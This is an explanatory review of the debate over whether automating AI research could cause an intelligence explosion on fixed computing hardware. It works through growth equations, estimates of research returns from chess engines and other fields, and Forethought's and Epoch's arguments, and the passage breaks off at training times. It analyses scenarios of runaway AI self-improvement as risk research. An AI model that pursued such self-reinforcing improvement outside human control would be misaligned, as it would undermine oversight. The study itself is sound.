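# Can AI research automation cause an intelligence explosion without more computing hardware?

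## What is in dispute, and the equation both sides use

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the software they run on, causing a large, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress while the amount of computing hardware stays fixed. Software here means everything in an AI system except the chips: the training algorithms, the neural network's design, the data, and the tools and prompts used with a finished model.

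Researchers at Forethought, a research organisation, argue that automating AI research could plausibly cause an intelligence explosion without more computing hardware. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, and others who write for it have raised two objections. The first is that testing an idea about AI takes computing power as well as thought, so millions of artificial researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. The second is that past software improvements came while hardware was growing quickly, so it is unclear how much software would have improved without that growth. Forethought takes much of its data from Epoch, and both use the same equation. They disagree about what should go into it and whether it still holds once the hardware stops growing.

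The scenario begins when AI research is fully automated, meaning that AI systems can do every task in AI research and development that humans now do. The industry has not reached that point. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the AI company Anthropic, whose systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

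### The loop

AI systems do research, and some of that research yields better software. Better software can let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then work on improving the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how fast the workforce grows compared with how fast improvements get harder to find.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy version that needs only arithmetic. A fixed set of chips runs one artificial researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Each doubling takes longer than the last,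 and the process fizzles out. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings last 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1.1, and their total never passes eight months, however many there are.

Research gets harder in both cases. With each doubling, the workforce also doubles, while the work needed for the next doubling triples in the first case and grows by half in the second. If that work exactly doubled, every doubling would take the same two months, which is the dividing line between the two cases.

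AI can also feed back on itself through hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) separates the software loop from one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and some improvements to a finished model take much less. Existing factories need many months to produce a useful stock of a better chip, and new factories take years to build. A software loop strong enough to run alone could therefore run its course before the hardware loops have properly started, which is why the fixed-hardware case matters so much. Assuming fixed hardware isolates the software loop. Nobody in the debate expects chip production to stop when AI research is automated, and Forethought points out that continued hardware growth would make an explosion more likely.

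### Three jobs for the chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats three uses of computing power, or "compute", separately in its model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, training compute produces an AI model, and inference compute runs trained models, including the ones that do research. A company with a fixed stock of chips can shift them between uses, but a chip running an artificial researcher cannot run that researcher's experiment at the same time.

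Inference compute determines the size of the artificial workforce. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained a model can run many copies. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. Chan and colleagues make a similar calculation for OpenAI, whose inference compute can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million artificial researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower.

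That figure is based on the assumption that systems as good as human experts will need about as much computing power to run as present ones, but they may need more. Forethought considers the possibility that the first such systems will need thousands of seconds of machine thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Even then, the same copies would do the work of more people as the software improved.

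The usual measure of the level of software is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance. If a new training method reaches the old result with half the compute, A doubles. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The training compute needed to match its text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A doubled about every nine months. Effective compute is A multiplied by physical compute. A developer can double it by buying twice as many chips or by making the software twice as efficient, but in a software-only explosion all the growth has to come from more efficient software.

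### The law of motion

The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy. In the notation of Chan and colleagues it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

The left side is how fast software improves, measured as the change in A per unit of time. E is research labour, the thinking and engineering that humans or AI systems put into AI research. The two Greek letters represent the two ways in which research can yield less progress than expected.

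λ (lambda) measures what extra researchers add at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1 they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call stepping on toes. At λ = 0.7, doubling the workforce multiplies the speed by about 1.6.

β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a constant workforce would improve software by the same percentage every year for ever. If β is 1, the term in A drops out, and a constant workforce adds the same absolute amount to A each year. That is a shrinking percentage, and each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before.

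Epoch's researchers use the same law. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it with the percentage growth rate on the left and a constant in front, which changes nothing of substance, and they give the name "returns to research effort" to the ratio

r = λ/β

Researchers can check this ratio against historical data. When research input and software both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. Equivalently, r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If research input in a field doubled every three years and its software doubled every two, r would be 1.5. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, mostly with wide margins of error.

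Full automation enters as one more assumption. Once AI systems do all the research, labour is no longer a separate quantity that grows with hiring. It grows with the software:

E = kA

The constant k depends on how many chips run the artificial researchers, and since the stock of chips is fixed, k is fixed too. Substituting kA for E gives

dA/dt = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

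(1/A) dA/dt = k^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on the right is positive, so the percentage growth rate of A rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller than β, this rate falls as the software improves. Since β is positive, λ is larger than β exactly when r is greater than 1.

E = kA is safest where A stands for the efficiency of running a model. Halve the compute per artificial researcher and the same chips run twice as many. But most measurements of A concern training, and a gain there yields a more capable system rather than more copies of the old one. To keep the equation, one has to suppose that a doubling of training efficiency is worth as much as a doubling of the number of researchers, an assumption Chan and colleagues themselves call potentially questionable. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same result from efficiency alone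 and remarks that what it describes is an efficiency explosion, with the intelligence of the systems left out. (Ord also uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. His threshold is 1 as well, but the two numbers are in general different.)

Take β = 1, and let the first doubling of A after full automation take six months. Each doubling then lasts 2^(1−λ) times as long as the one before:

| | λ = 1.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 |
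|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1.4 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 76% | 100% | 123% |
| First doubling | 6.0 months | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 4.5 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Third | 3.4 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 2.6 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| Fifth | 2.0 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| Time to a 32-fold gain | about 19 months | 30 months | about 47 months |

With λ = 1.4, the doublings take a little under 25 months in total, after which the formula gives infinite A, which no real process can reach. Chan and colleagues note that computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

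The value 1.4 is close to the average λ in Chan and colleagues' projection, but it is strange if the stepping-on-toes story is taken literally, because it means that doubling the workforce more than doubles the speed. Ord gives 1 as the ceiling for λ. An r of 1.4 could also come from λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, in which case each doubling would take 87% as long as the last rather than 76%. So r determines whether progress speeds up, while the difference between λ and β determines how quickly its speed changes. This is also why, when r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last in Forethought's model, which ignores stepping on toes and sets λ to 1, rather than 23% longer as in the table.

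### What the derivation leaves out

These equations leave out the compute used for experiments. They include chips only through k, as hardware for running artificial researchers. Chan and colleagues say they ignore compute and data bottlenecks for simplicity. Erdil and colleagues had warned in 2024 that measurements of software progress might be missing the growth of experiment compute as an input.

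How much the omission matters depends on whether labour and experiment compute are complements or substitutes. When inputs are complements, the scarce one limits output, however plentiful the other becomes. Bakers and ovens are complements, so in a bakery with one oven, a second baker helps a little but a twentieth has little to do. Gas and electric ovens are substitutes, because a bakery short of one can use more of the other. Most cases lie between these extremes. Extra bakers could schedule the oven better, or reject a bad recipe before anyone bakes it. Forethought expects something similar of abundant AI labour, which could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop a run once the result is clear. Better recipes might also need less oven time, just as more efficient algorithms reduce the compute a given experiment needs.

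Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, replace E with a quantity that depends on both research labour and experiment compute. If sustained growth needs both and experiment compute is fixed, total research input stops growing with the number of artificial researchers and becomes proportional to the compute. The argument for an explosion then fails whatever the value of λ/β. Leaving out experiment compute is the most serious gap in the derivation, because no measurement of r, however precise, could close it. Forethought acknowledges this problem and lowers its own estimate of r to allow for constant hardware, and its *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats research labour and experiment compute as separate inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to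 estimate from company data how far one can replace the other, using a substitution formula that is central to the later debate.

### Different meanings of "explosion"

Some of the disagreement is only about what "intelligence explosion" means. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, requires only a series of rapid algorithmic advances that lead to greater capabilities. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips, which corresponds to r above 1 in the simple model. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold, and allow that an explosion could happen without acceleration if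 replacing humans with AI made progress much faster and progress then stayed at that pace.

One of Forethought's illustrations shows that people can agree on every doubling time and still disagree, under these definitions, about whether an explosion occurred. It sets r at 0.7 and assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes one month, because the new workforce is so large. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about 30-fold in under a year, which would take about two and a half years at one doubling every six months. Forethought calls this a fizzle because progress slows from the first month on. Davidson and colleagues, whose paper Forethought published in the same month, could call it an explosion. Ho and Whitfill describe an explosion as multiple years of progress compressed into one, which fits this case, but they also tie it to r above 1. Chan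 and colleagues require self-sustaining acceleration, so by their definition this is not an explosion.

The definitions of an explosion can also give different answers when r is above 1. Ord considers the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved successor that does the next round of research. If that time has a minimum, say because a training run cannot be shorter than some number of days, A can still grow faster than any exponential for a while, but it cannot reach infinity by any finite date. Several years of progress might then fit into a few months, which would count as an explosion under Chan and colleagues' definition but not under Cunningham and colleagues'.

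## From I. J. Good's conjecture to the first measurements, 1965 to 2024

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), thirty years before Jones's equation. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

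An intelligence explosion happens only if the gains from each generation of machines stay large and the intervals between generations stay short, and Good's famous passage gives no reason to expect either. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% more capable, the successor manages a 5% improvement, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires, but capability never rises more than about 21% above the first machine's. If each generation is instead 10% better but takes twice as long to design as the one before, capability grows without limit, but ever more slowly.

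### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long exchange of blog posts whether generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the question as a problem about returns on investment. He asked how much extra cognitive work an AI system gets back when it spends cognitive work on improving itself, and what happens when it reinvests that extra work too.

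Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron, is above 1, and dies out if it is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same k can therefore mean slow growth or a disaster, depending on how long each generation takes. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium is not intelligent, but the distinction also applies to AI research, where the length of a research cycle matters as well as the return on it.

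Yudkowsky then laid out three positions. On the most pessimistic, most hard problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an AI that reinvests its work gains only the logarithm of what it puts in, and the process soon peters out. He attributed the middle position to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. It starts from the world economy, where smart agents keep reinvesting their discoveries and growth has been roughly exponential for many decades. On this view, no single AI would contribute more than a small fraction of the world's progress in computer science, so AI would raise the growth rate gradually as it took over more of the work. Hanson had still predicted that the economy would reach a doubling time of between a month and a year.

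Yudkowsky argued in the debate that past growth is a poor guide, because people could never use its gains to build better brains. Farming, science and computers all came from brains of essentially the same design. An AI, he thought, could use its gains to get more processors or better algorithms for itself without waiting for new chip factories.

One of Yudkowsky's arguments used Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power. If human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months, and the engineers then start running on those chips, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe these figures, but he argued that any smooth rise in difficulty steep enough to prevent an explosion would also have prevented the exponential progress that human engineers had already achieved.

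Growth in the number of engineers weakens that argument. Yudkowsky observed elsewhere in the report that Intel's research effort had also grown exponentially, though with a longer doubling time than the chips. A growing workforce can keep progress exponential while ideas get harder to find, so exponential progress alone cannot rule out a fizzle. A more informative measure is how fast output grew relative to input, called r in the later debate. Yudkowsky did not estimate r, but he suggested starting with a model of how chess programs improve with computing resources and the time engineers spend on the algorithms.

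### Harder to find, and still above 1

Economists made the first systematic comparison of research inputs and outputs. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured research effort and research productivity across industries, products and firms. Effort rose substantially nearly everywhere they looked, while productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues attributed continued exponential growth to large increases in research effort that offset falling productivity.

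The chip figures favor an intelligence explosion, even though ideas got much harder to find. The 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about every two years, which is more than twenty doublings over the same period. Dividing the density doublings by the effort doublings gives an r of roughly 5, meaning that each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of density. The finding that β is positive therefore doesn't determine whether r is above or below 1.

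For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found much lower returns. They measured output as total factor productivity, the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not account for. Their central estimate corresponds to an r of about 0.32. With returns that low, a fully automated research sector would slow down if its growth depended only on its own ideas.

An economy can also reinvest in machines, which lowers the value of r needed for growth to accelerate. In an appendix, Erdil and colleagues add this second loop to a simple growth model. Output is Y = AK^α, where K is capital and α measures how much extra capital raises output. The economy turns a constant share of output into new capital, and capital also does the research, so K replaces E in the law of motion. If everything grows at a steady rate, output and capital must grow together, which requires productivity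 to grow at 1−α times the rate of capital. The law of motion requires it to grow at r times the rate of capital. Both can hold only if r + α = 1. When r + α is greater than 1, growth accelerates and output in the model reaches infinity in finite time. When it is less than 1, growth slows.

So an r of 0.32 is enough for accelerating growth if α is above 0.68, meaning that doubling capital raises output by at least 60%. In the fixed-hardware scenario, K cannot grow, so growth accelerates only if r itself exceeds 1.

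### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, who later co-wrote *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, built both loops into a forecasting model while at the funder Open Philanthropy. His report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) assumes that AI capabilities rise continuously with effective compute. Earlier forecasts in this style assumed that algorithms and hardware improve at fixed exponential rates. In Davidson's model, both respond to research spending through Jones-type equations, and AI systems gradually take over research tasks, starting long before they can do all of them. Researchers at Epoch coded the model and ran its simulations.

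The model measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by their value, to AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that training the second would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first. He expected effective compute in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year in that period, and possibly a hundredfold. A 10,000-fold increase takes just under six years at the first rate and two years at the second. He gave about a 60% chance that takeoff would last less than five years and about a 15% chance that it would last less than one, but warned that these figures were not robust. Once AI could do all of these tasks, he expected systems far beyond human ability within another year, because so much artificial labour would be available for AI research.

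Davidson's forecast covered hardware as well as software. In his fastest scenarios, an important part of the speed comes from developers buying a larger share of the world's existing chips, which a company with a fixed stock cannot do. But the model also includes the software loop, which requires a value for r. Davidson estimated r by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research input. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues examined, among other questions, whether this method is reliable.

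### Getting r out of a noisy record

Dividing growth rates gives the correct r if software efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily for long enough to settle into a fixed relationship. Real records are often short and irregular. If software efficiency is still catching up with an earlier rise in research effort, or is in an early burst of easy gains, the division gives the wrong r.

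Erdil and colleagues therefore add a random term to the law of motion and estimate λ and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the actual history most probable. To measure the uncertainty, they repeat the fit on 100 resampled versions of the record and look at the spread of the estimates. The method needs a lot of data because the equation has three unknowns (λ, β and a constant) even without noise.

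They first tried it on the US productivity data of Bloom and colleagues, which run from 1948 to 2014. The input is the number of researchers, which Bloom and colleagues estimated by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and the input by 5.15%, so dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. Maximum likelihood gives 0.245, which seems to confirm that estimate.

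The data do not show clearly whether the researchers had any effect on productivity. The two series rise almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974, so Erdil and colleagues cannot separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. They calculate that the 67 annual figures carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. Their best fit has a λ of 1.33 with a standard error of about 0.8, and they could not reject a λ of zero, at which research effort makes no difference (p = 0.13).

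If we assume that λ is positive, the estimate of r is about 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.056. Most people would assume this, since otherwise research would either have no effect on productivity or reduce it. But then the belief that research drives productivity comes from outside the data. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who rejects the assumption has little reason to trust the figure of 0.32, and they apply the same criticism to the other fields that Bloom and colleagues studied.

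### Why chess engines

Chess offered much better data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program and one of the strongest in existence. Its developers update it often and measure how much each new version gains in Elo, the rating scale for chess players. They also publish the record of Fishtest, a distributed network of computers that tests proposed changes to the program. Erdil and colleagues could therefore track daily research input and had 255 usable observations of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Input and output were also much less correlated than in the US data, so the researchers could estimate λ and β separately.

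They first had to convert Elo points into efficiency. Stockfish's developers had published figures showing that the program gains about 99 points from each doubling of computing time, so a new version that is 99 points stronger counts as twice as efficient. Yudkowsky had pointed out that exponentially more computing produces only a linear rise in Elo, so chess research appears to have severely diminishing returns if one counts points and to progress exponentially if one counts the computing saved. The computing saved is the relevant measure for the software loop, because the size of an artificial workforce depends on how much computing each worker needs.

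The fit gives λ = 0.392, β = 0.476 and r = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 on r. The estimate of r is just under the threshold, but its 90% interval, roughly 0.58 to 1.07, includes values above it. This time the data do show an effect of research input, with p = 0.004 against the hypothesis that λ is zero. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80% of the observations and predicted the remaining observations. The version in which input matters did slightly better than the version in which it does not.

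Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. That estimate would be right only if the 55% rate could last. On the fitted parameters, 23% annual growth in tests can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year in the long run.

The exponents λ and β are so close that if efficiency gains fed back into research effort one for one, as in the equation E = kA, each doubling of efficiency would take only about 6% longer than the one before. This is technically a fizzle, but the slowdown is very gradual. Even after efficiency had risen a thousandfold, the next doubling would take less than twice as long as the first.

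The chess estimate has two weaknesses. First, developers and volunteers may run more tests when the program seems to be on a promising path, so progress may cause effort as well as result from it. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this and found none. Second, Fishtest does not count work done in the far larger field that developed neural networks, yet the largest single gain came in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

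The chess estimate measures research input by the number of Fishtest runs. Each run is an experiment that uses computing time, and the count does not record how many people were thinking about chess or for how long. The best-documented estimate of r in the survey is therefore an estimate of the returns to experiments. A company with a fixed stock of chips could run more artificial researchers by reducing the computing each one needs, but that would not in itself give it more computing for tests. Applying the chess figure to research labour requires assuming that the number of useful tests would grow along with the number of researchers, and sceptics of a software-only explosion came to doubt that assumption.

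### Four fields with one observation each

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over many years. They covered four fields:

- computer vision, where the output is the efficiency of training programs that recognise images
- reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error and the output is how little experience they need
- SAT solvers, which work out whether a logical formula can be made true
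- linear programming, a standard method for finding the best way to allocate limited resources.

In each case the input is the number of different people who published papers on the subject, according to the academic database OpenAlex. The survey contains no estimate for language models, which the debate is mostly about.

One growth rate cannot determine several unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian inference. They started with a deliberately vague range of possible values and used the observed growth rate to narrow it. Their initial 90% interval for r was 0.027 to 37.5. The table gives the results, with chess and the US economy for comparison.

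| Field | Growth of output | Research input | r | 90% interval | r by simple division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish), 2013–2024 | 55% a year | Tests per day | 0.83 | about 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | doubles every 9 months | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | doubles every 11 months | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | doubles every 2 years | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
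| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | doubles every 6.3 years | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| US economy, 1948–2014 | 1.41% a year | Researchers | 0.25 (if λ > 0) | standard error 0.056 | 0.27 |

All four new medians are above 1, but they depend on the simple method more than they appear to. Erdil and colleagues set the starting assumptions so that the result of simple division was the typical case, and a single observation can do little to change the estimate. The medians end up at or somewhat below the figures from simple division. In chess, where there was enough data to check, simple division overstated r almost threefold. An error of the same size in computer vision would put r at about 0.5. There is no evidence that the error in computer vision is that large, but one observation is not enough to tell.

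The highest estimate, an r of 3.5 for SAT solving, also has the weakest foundation. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider concluded in 2020 that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to SAT solving as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling of hardware to infer that software also doubled every two years. By their figures, the number of authors doubled only about every eight years, and comparing the two rates gives the estimate. If SAT researchers benefited from work in neighbouring fields, or from faster computers for testing their ideas, the true return to their own effort was lower.

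In computer vision, the count of authors could bias r in either direction. It draws only on papers that OpenAlex tags with both computer vision and deep learning, a combination that was new in 2012. Narrow counts in young fields tend to grow very fast because they start from almost nothing, so a broader count of vision researchers would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r. But the count also leaves out the rapidly growing computing power that researchers used for experiments. Including it would attribute less of the progress to the researchers themselves and lower r.

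Even so, the computer vision figure was the natural one to build on, because it concerns neural network training and has the narrowest interval of the four. Forethought started from it in 2025 and adjusted it for the differences between past research and a fully automated lab. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* later revisited the measurements themselves.

### Epoch's own conclusion

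Epoch AI's post *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* discusses what the paper's estimates imply for AI. Epoch gave the chess estimate the most weight because of the data, and called it weak evidence against an explosion, provided that AI research resembles improving chess engines. Taking all the fields together, Epoch thought it "very plausible" that the returns to software research exceed 1. The post describes none of the results as statistically significant, although the 90% interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

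Epoch AI also pointed out that the threshold, which concerns the efficiency of running AI researchers, does not mean the same thing in every field. Computer vision and reinforcement learning arguably resemble modern AI more closely than SAT solving does, but the computer vision estimate is about training, and the reinforcement learning estimate is about how much experience a program needs. The measures closer to running efficiency come from programs that play chess or solve equations.

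The most important reservation was that software progress probably also depends on experiments, and better software elsewhere may not much reduce the computing those experiments need. Epoch AI warned that the simple model would then overstate the case for an explosion. If labour and experiments are complements, r may not determine whether an explosion occurs.

Epoch AI saw a possible sign of that dependence in the fact that hardware and software had historically improved at similarly rapid rates. Better hardware may let researchers explore more complex algorithms and find some that are more efficient. The similar rates are weak evidence for this, since rising investment could have driven both. But if better hardware does help researchers find more efficient algorithms, every estimate in the table may be too high for a fixed stock of chips.

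Epoch AI concluded that the data were consistent with an explosion from software alone but were not strong evidence for one. It was considerably more confident about the case in which AI automates research and the stock of computing also grows. It thought accelerating growth was likely in that case because research effort can rise faster than software efficiency, so an r somewhat below 1 can be enough.

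## March 2025: Forethought's case for acceleration on fixed hardware

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Eth and Davidson used Epoch's 2024 estimates to make a more definite case for a software-only explosion than Epoch had. They concluded that one was "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed and people did nothing to slow it down.

Forethought expected the switch to AI researchers to speed up software progress immediately. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on r, which Forethought estimated at roughly 0.5 to 2 on fixed hardware.

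### The new workforce

Eth and Davidson define full automation as the point at which AI systems could replace any research or engineering worker at a leading AI company who could do the job remotely. These systems would have to match people even at the tasks AI is worst at, so Eth and Davidson expect the first ones to be far better than people at many other tasks. Progress should also speed up before full automation, because if AI did 95% of the work, human researchers could put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5%.

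The number of copies a developer can run grows with the size of its models. With 100 times as much training compute, the best choice is a model about ten times larger, trained on about ten times as much data. Each copy needs ten times as much compute to run, so the chips that trained the model can run ten times as many copies as before. On this basis, Eth and Davidson expected the hundreds of thousands of copies possible in 2025 to become many millions within a few years.

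They estimate that hundreds of thousands of people do some kind of AI software research, but few of them work on the most advanced systems. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations may be only in the "double digits".

Eth and Davidson guess that the new workforce would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. The six months is a compromise between two measurements. Epoch found that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given quality halved every 3.6 months, but part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

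A three- to sixfold speed-up is modest for such a large workforce. If research labour grew a thousandfold and progress sped up only sixfold, λ would be about 0.26, which means that the AI researchers would duplicate a lot of work or spend much of their time waiting for something else. Yet Eth and Davidson set λ to 1 in their curves for the following year. With r at 1.25, the pace of progress doubles after every five doublings of software if λ is 1, but only after every nineteen if λ is 0.26. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that a lower λ would bring their curves closer to steady exponential growth, but they expect AI systems to coordinate better than people do because the systems can share databases and copy themselves.

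### What counts as a doubling

If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If r is 0.9, only about 30 doublings occur in the first year, even if the first takes just three days. Eth and Davidson equate those 30 doublings with about five years of progress at the 2025 rate, and the following years would bring much less.

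Better software can let AI systems run on less compute, or it can make them more capable. Eth and Davidson measure both in one unit. A gain in capability counts as one doubling of software if it raises the systems' research output as much as running twice as many copies would. Research labour is then proportional to software by definition, which makes r = 1 the correct threshold. Eth and Davidson admit that this unit is hard to apply before AI systems do the research. Historical estimates of r measure efficiency, mostly in training, so they have to convert the estimates to this unit.

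### From 1.4 to a range around 1

Their main starting point is the estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision. They also cite unpublished work at Epoch suggesting that r is at least as high for language models. As a rough check, they compare the median improvement in algorithms of all kinds, 28% a year on large problems, with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of 4, though they warn that its assumptions are questionable.

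Eth and Davidson then raise r by up to a factor of two to include improvements to finished models. Developers can fine-tune a model with a short extra round of training, write better prompts for it, or build scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and work in several steps. These gains multiply with gains in training, so a model that is twice as efficient to train and then twice as effective in use counts as two doublings. They cite an informal Anthropic estimate that such enhancements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, compared with 2.8-fold for better training algorithms. If both rates are right, software doubles about twice as often as it would from training gains alone. But r doubles only if the same growth in research effort produced both kinds of gain. The estimate also comes from a period when many of these techniques were new, and the easiest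 gains may run out.

Accounting for new capabilities raises the estimate by another factor of about two. A developer can use a gain in training efficiency to train a smarter model, and one smarter researcher may be worth more than two ordinary ones. Eth and Davidson observe that most of AI's recent economic value came from new abilities rather than from doing old tasks more cheaply. This supports an upward adjustment but provides little evidence for its size.

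Multiplying 1.4 by both factors gives 5.6. Eth and Davidson settle on a lower range of about 1 to 4, then reduce it because the hardware is fixed. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates of r may have come from growing compute, so doubling labour alone may achieve less than doubling all the inputs did.

Estimates for chips have the same problem. Davidson had earlier estimated r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history, and about 5 for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. Those figures measure progress per doubling of research spending, and much of the extra spending went to more expensive experiments rather than more labour.

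Eth and Davidson also consider whether each new scale of hardware gave researchers new easy improvements to find, which would run out if the scale stopped growing. To allow for this, they lower their range to about 0.5 to 2. The lower end applies if progress needs large experiments, and the upper end if prompting and scaffolding can bring large gains. No measurement determines the size of this reduction, and the resulting range is centred proportionally on the threshold of 1, running from half of it to double.

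In a separate calculation, Davidson estimates a value for each step. He and his colleagues cite the result, an r of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

| Step | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 | Data on training efficiency and numbers of authors |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7, human productivity studies 2.5; Davidson chose 2 |
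| Improvements after training | 4 | Judgement, within a range of 1 to 2 |
| No growth in experiment compute | 3 | Judgement |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 | Two measurements of progress in computer vision |
| Returns fall as software nears physical limits | 1.2 | Judgement about how far away the limits are |

The correction for the scale of hardware is based on data, but the comparison is rough. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in image recognition and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch's figure was nine months. Holding performance fixed leaves out algorithms that help only at larger scales, so Davidson multiplied r by 9/16. Some of the gap may also come from differences in the years the two studies cover and the methods they use.

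Because the steps mostly multiply, changing any one of them can move r across the threshold of 1. Removing the factor of two for capability would lower the final r to about 0.6, while removing the correction for hardware scale would raise it to about 2.1. Davidson's range for r runs from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2, and is uniform on a log scale. This gives a 58% chance that r is above 1.

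### If every new model takes months to train

Training time could prevent rapid software progress even if r is above 1. Pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model acquires most of its abilities, can occupy large data centres for several months. If each generation of AI can build only a slightly better successor, and each successor takes months to train, progress could be slow however many researchers are at work.

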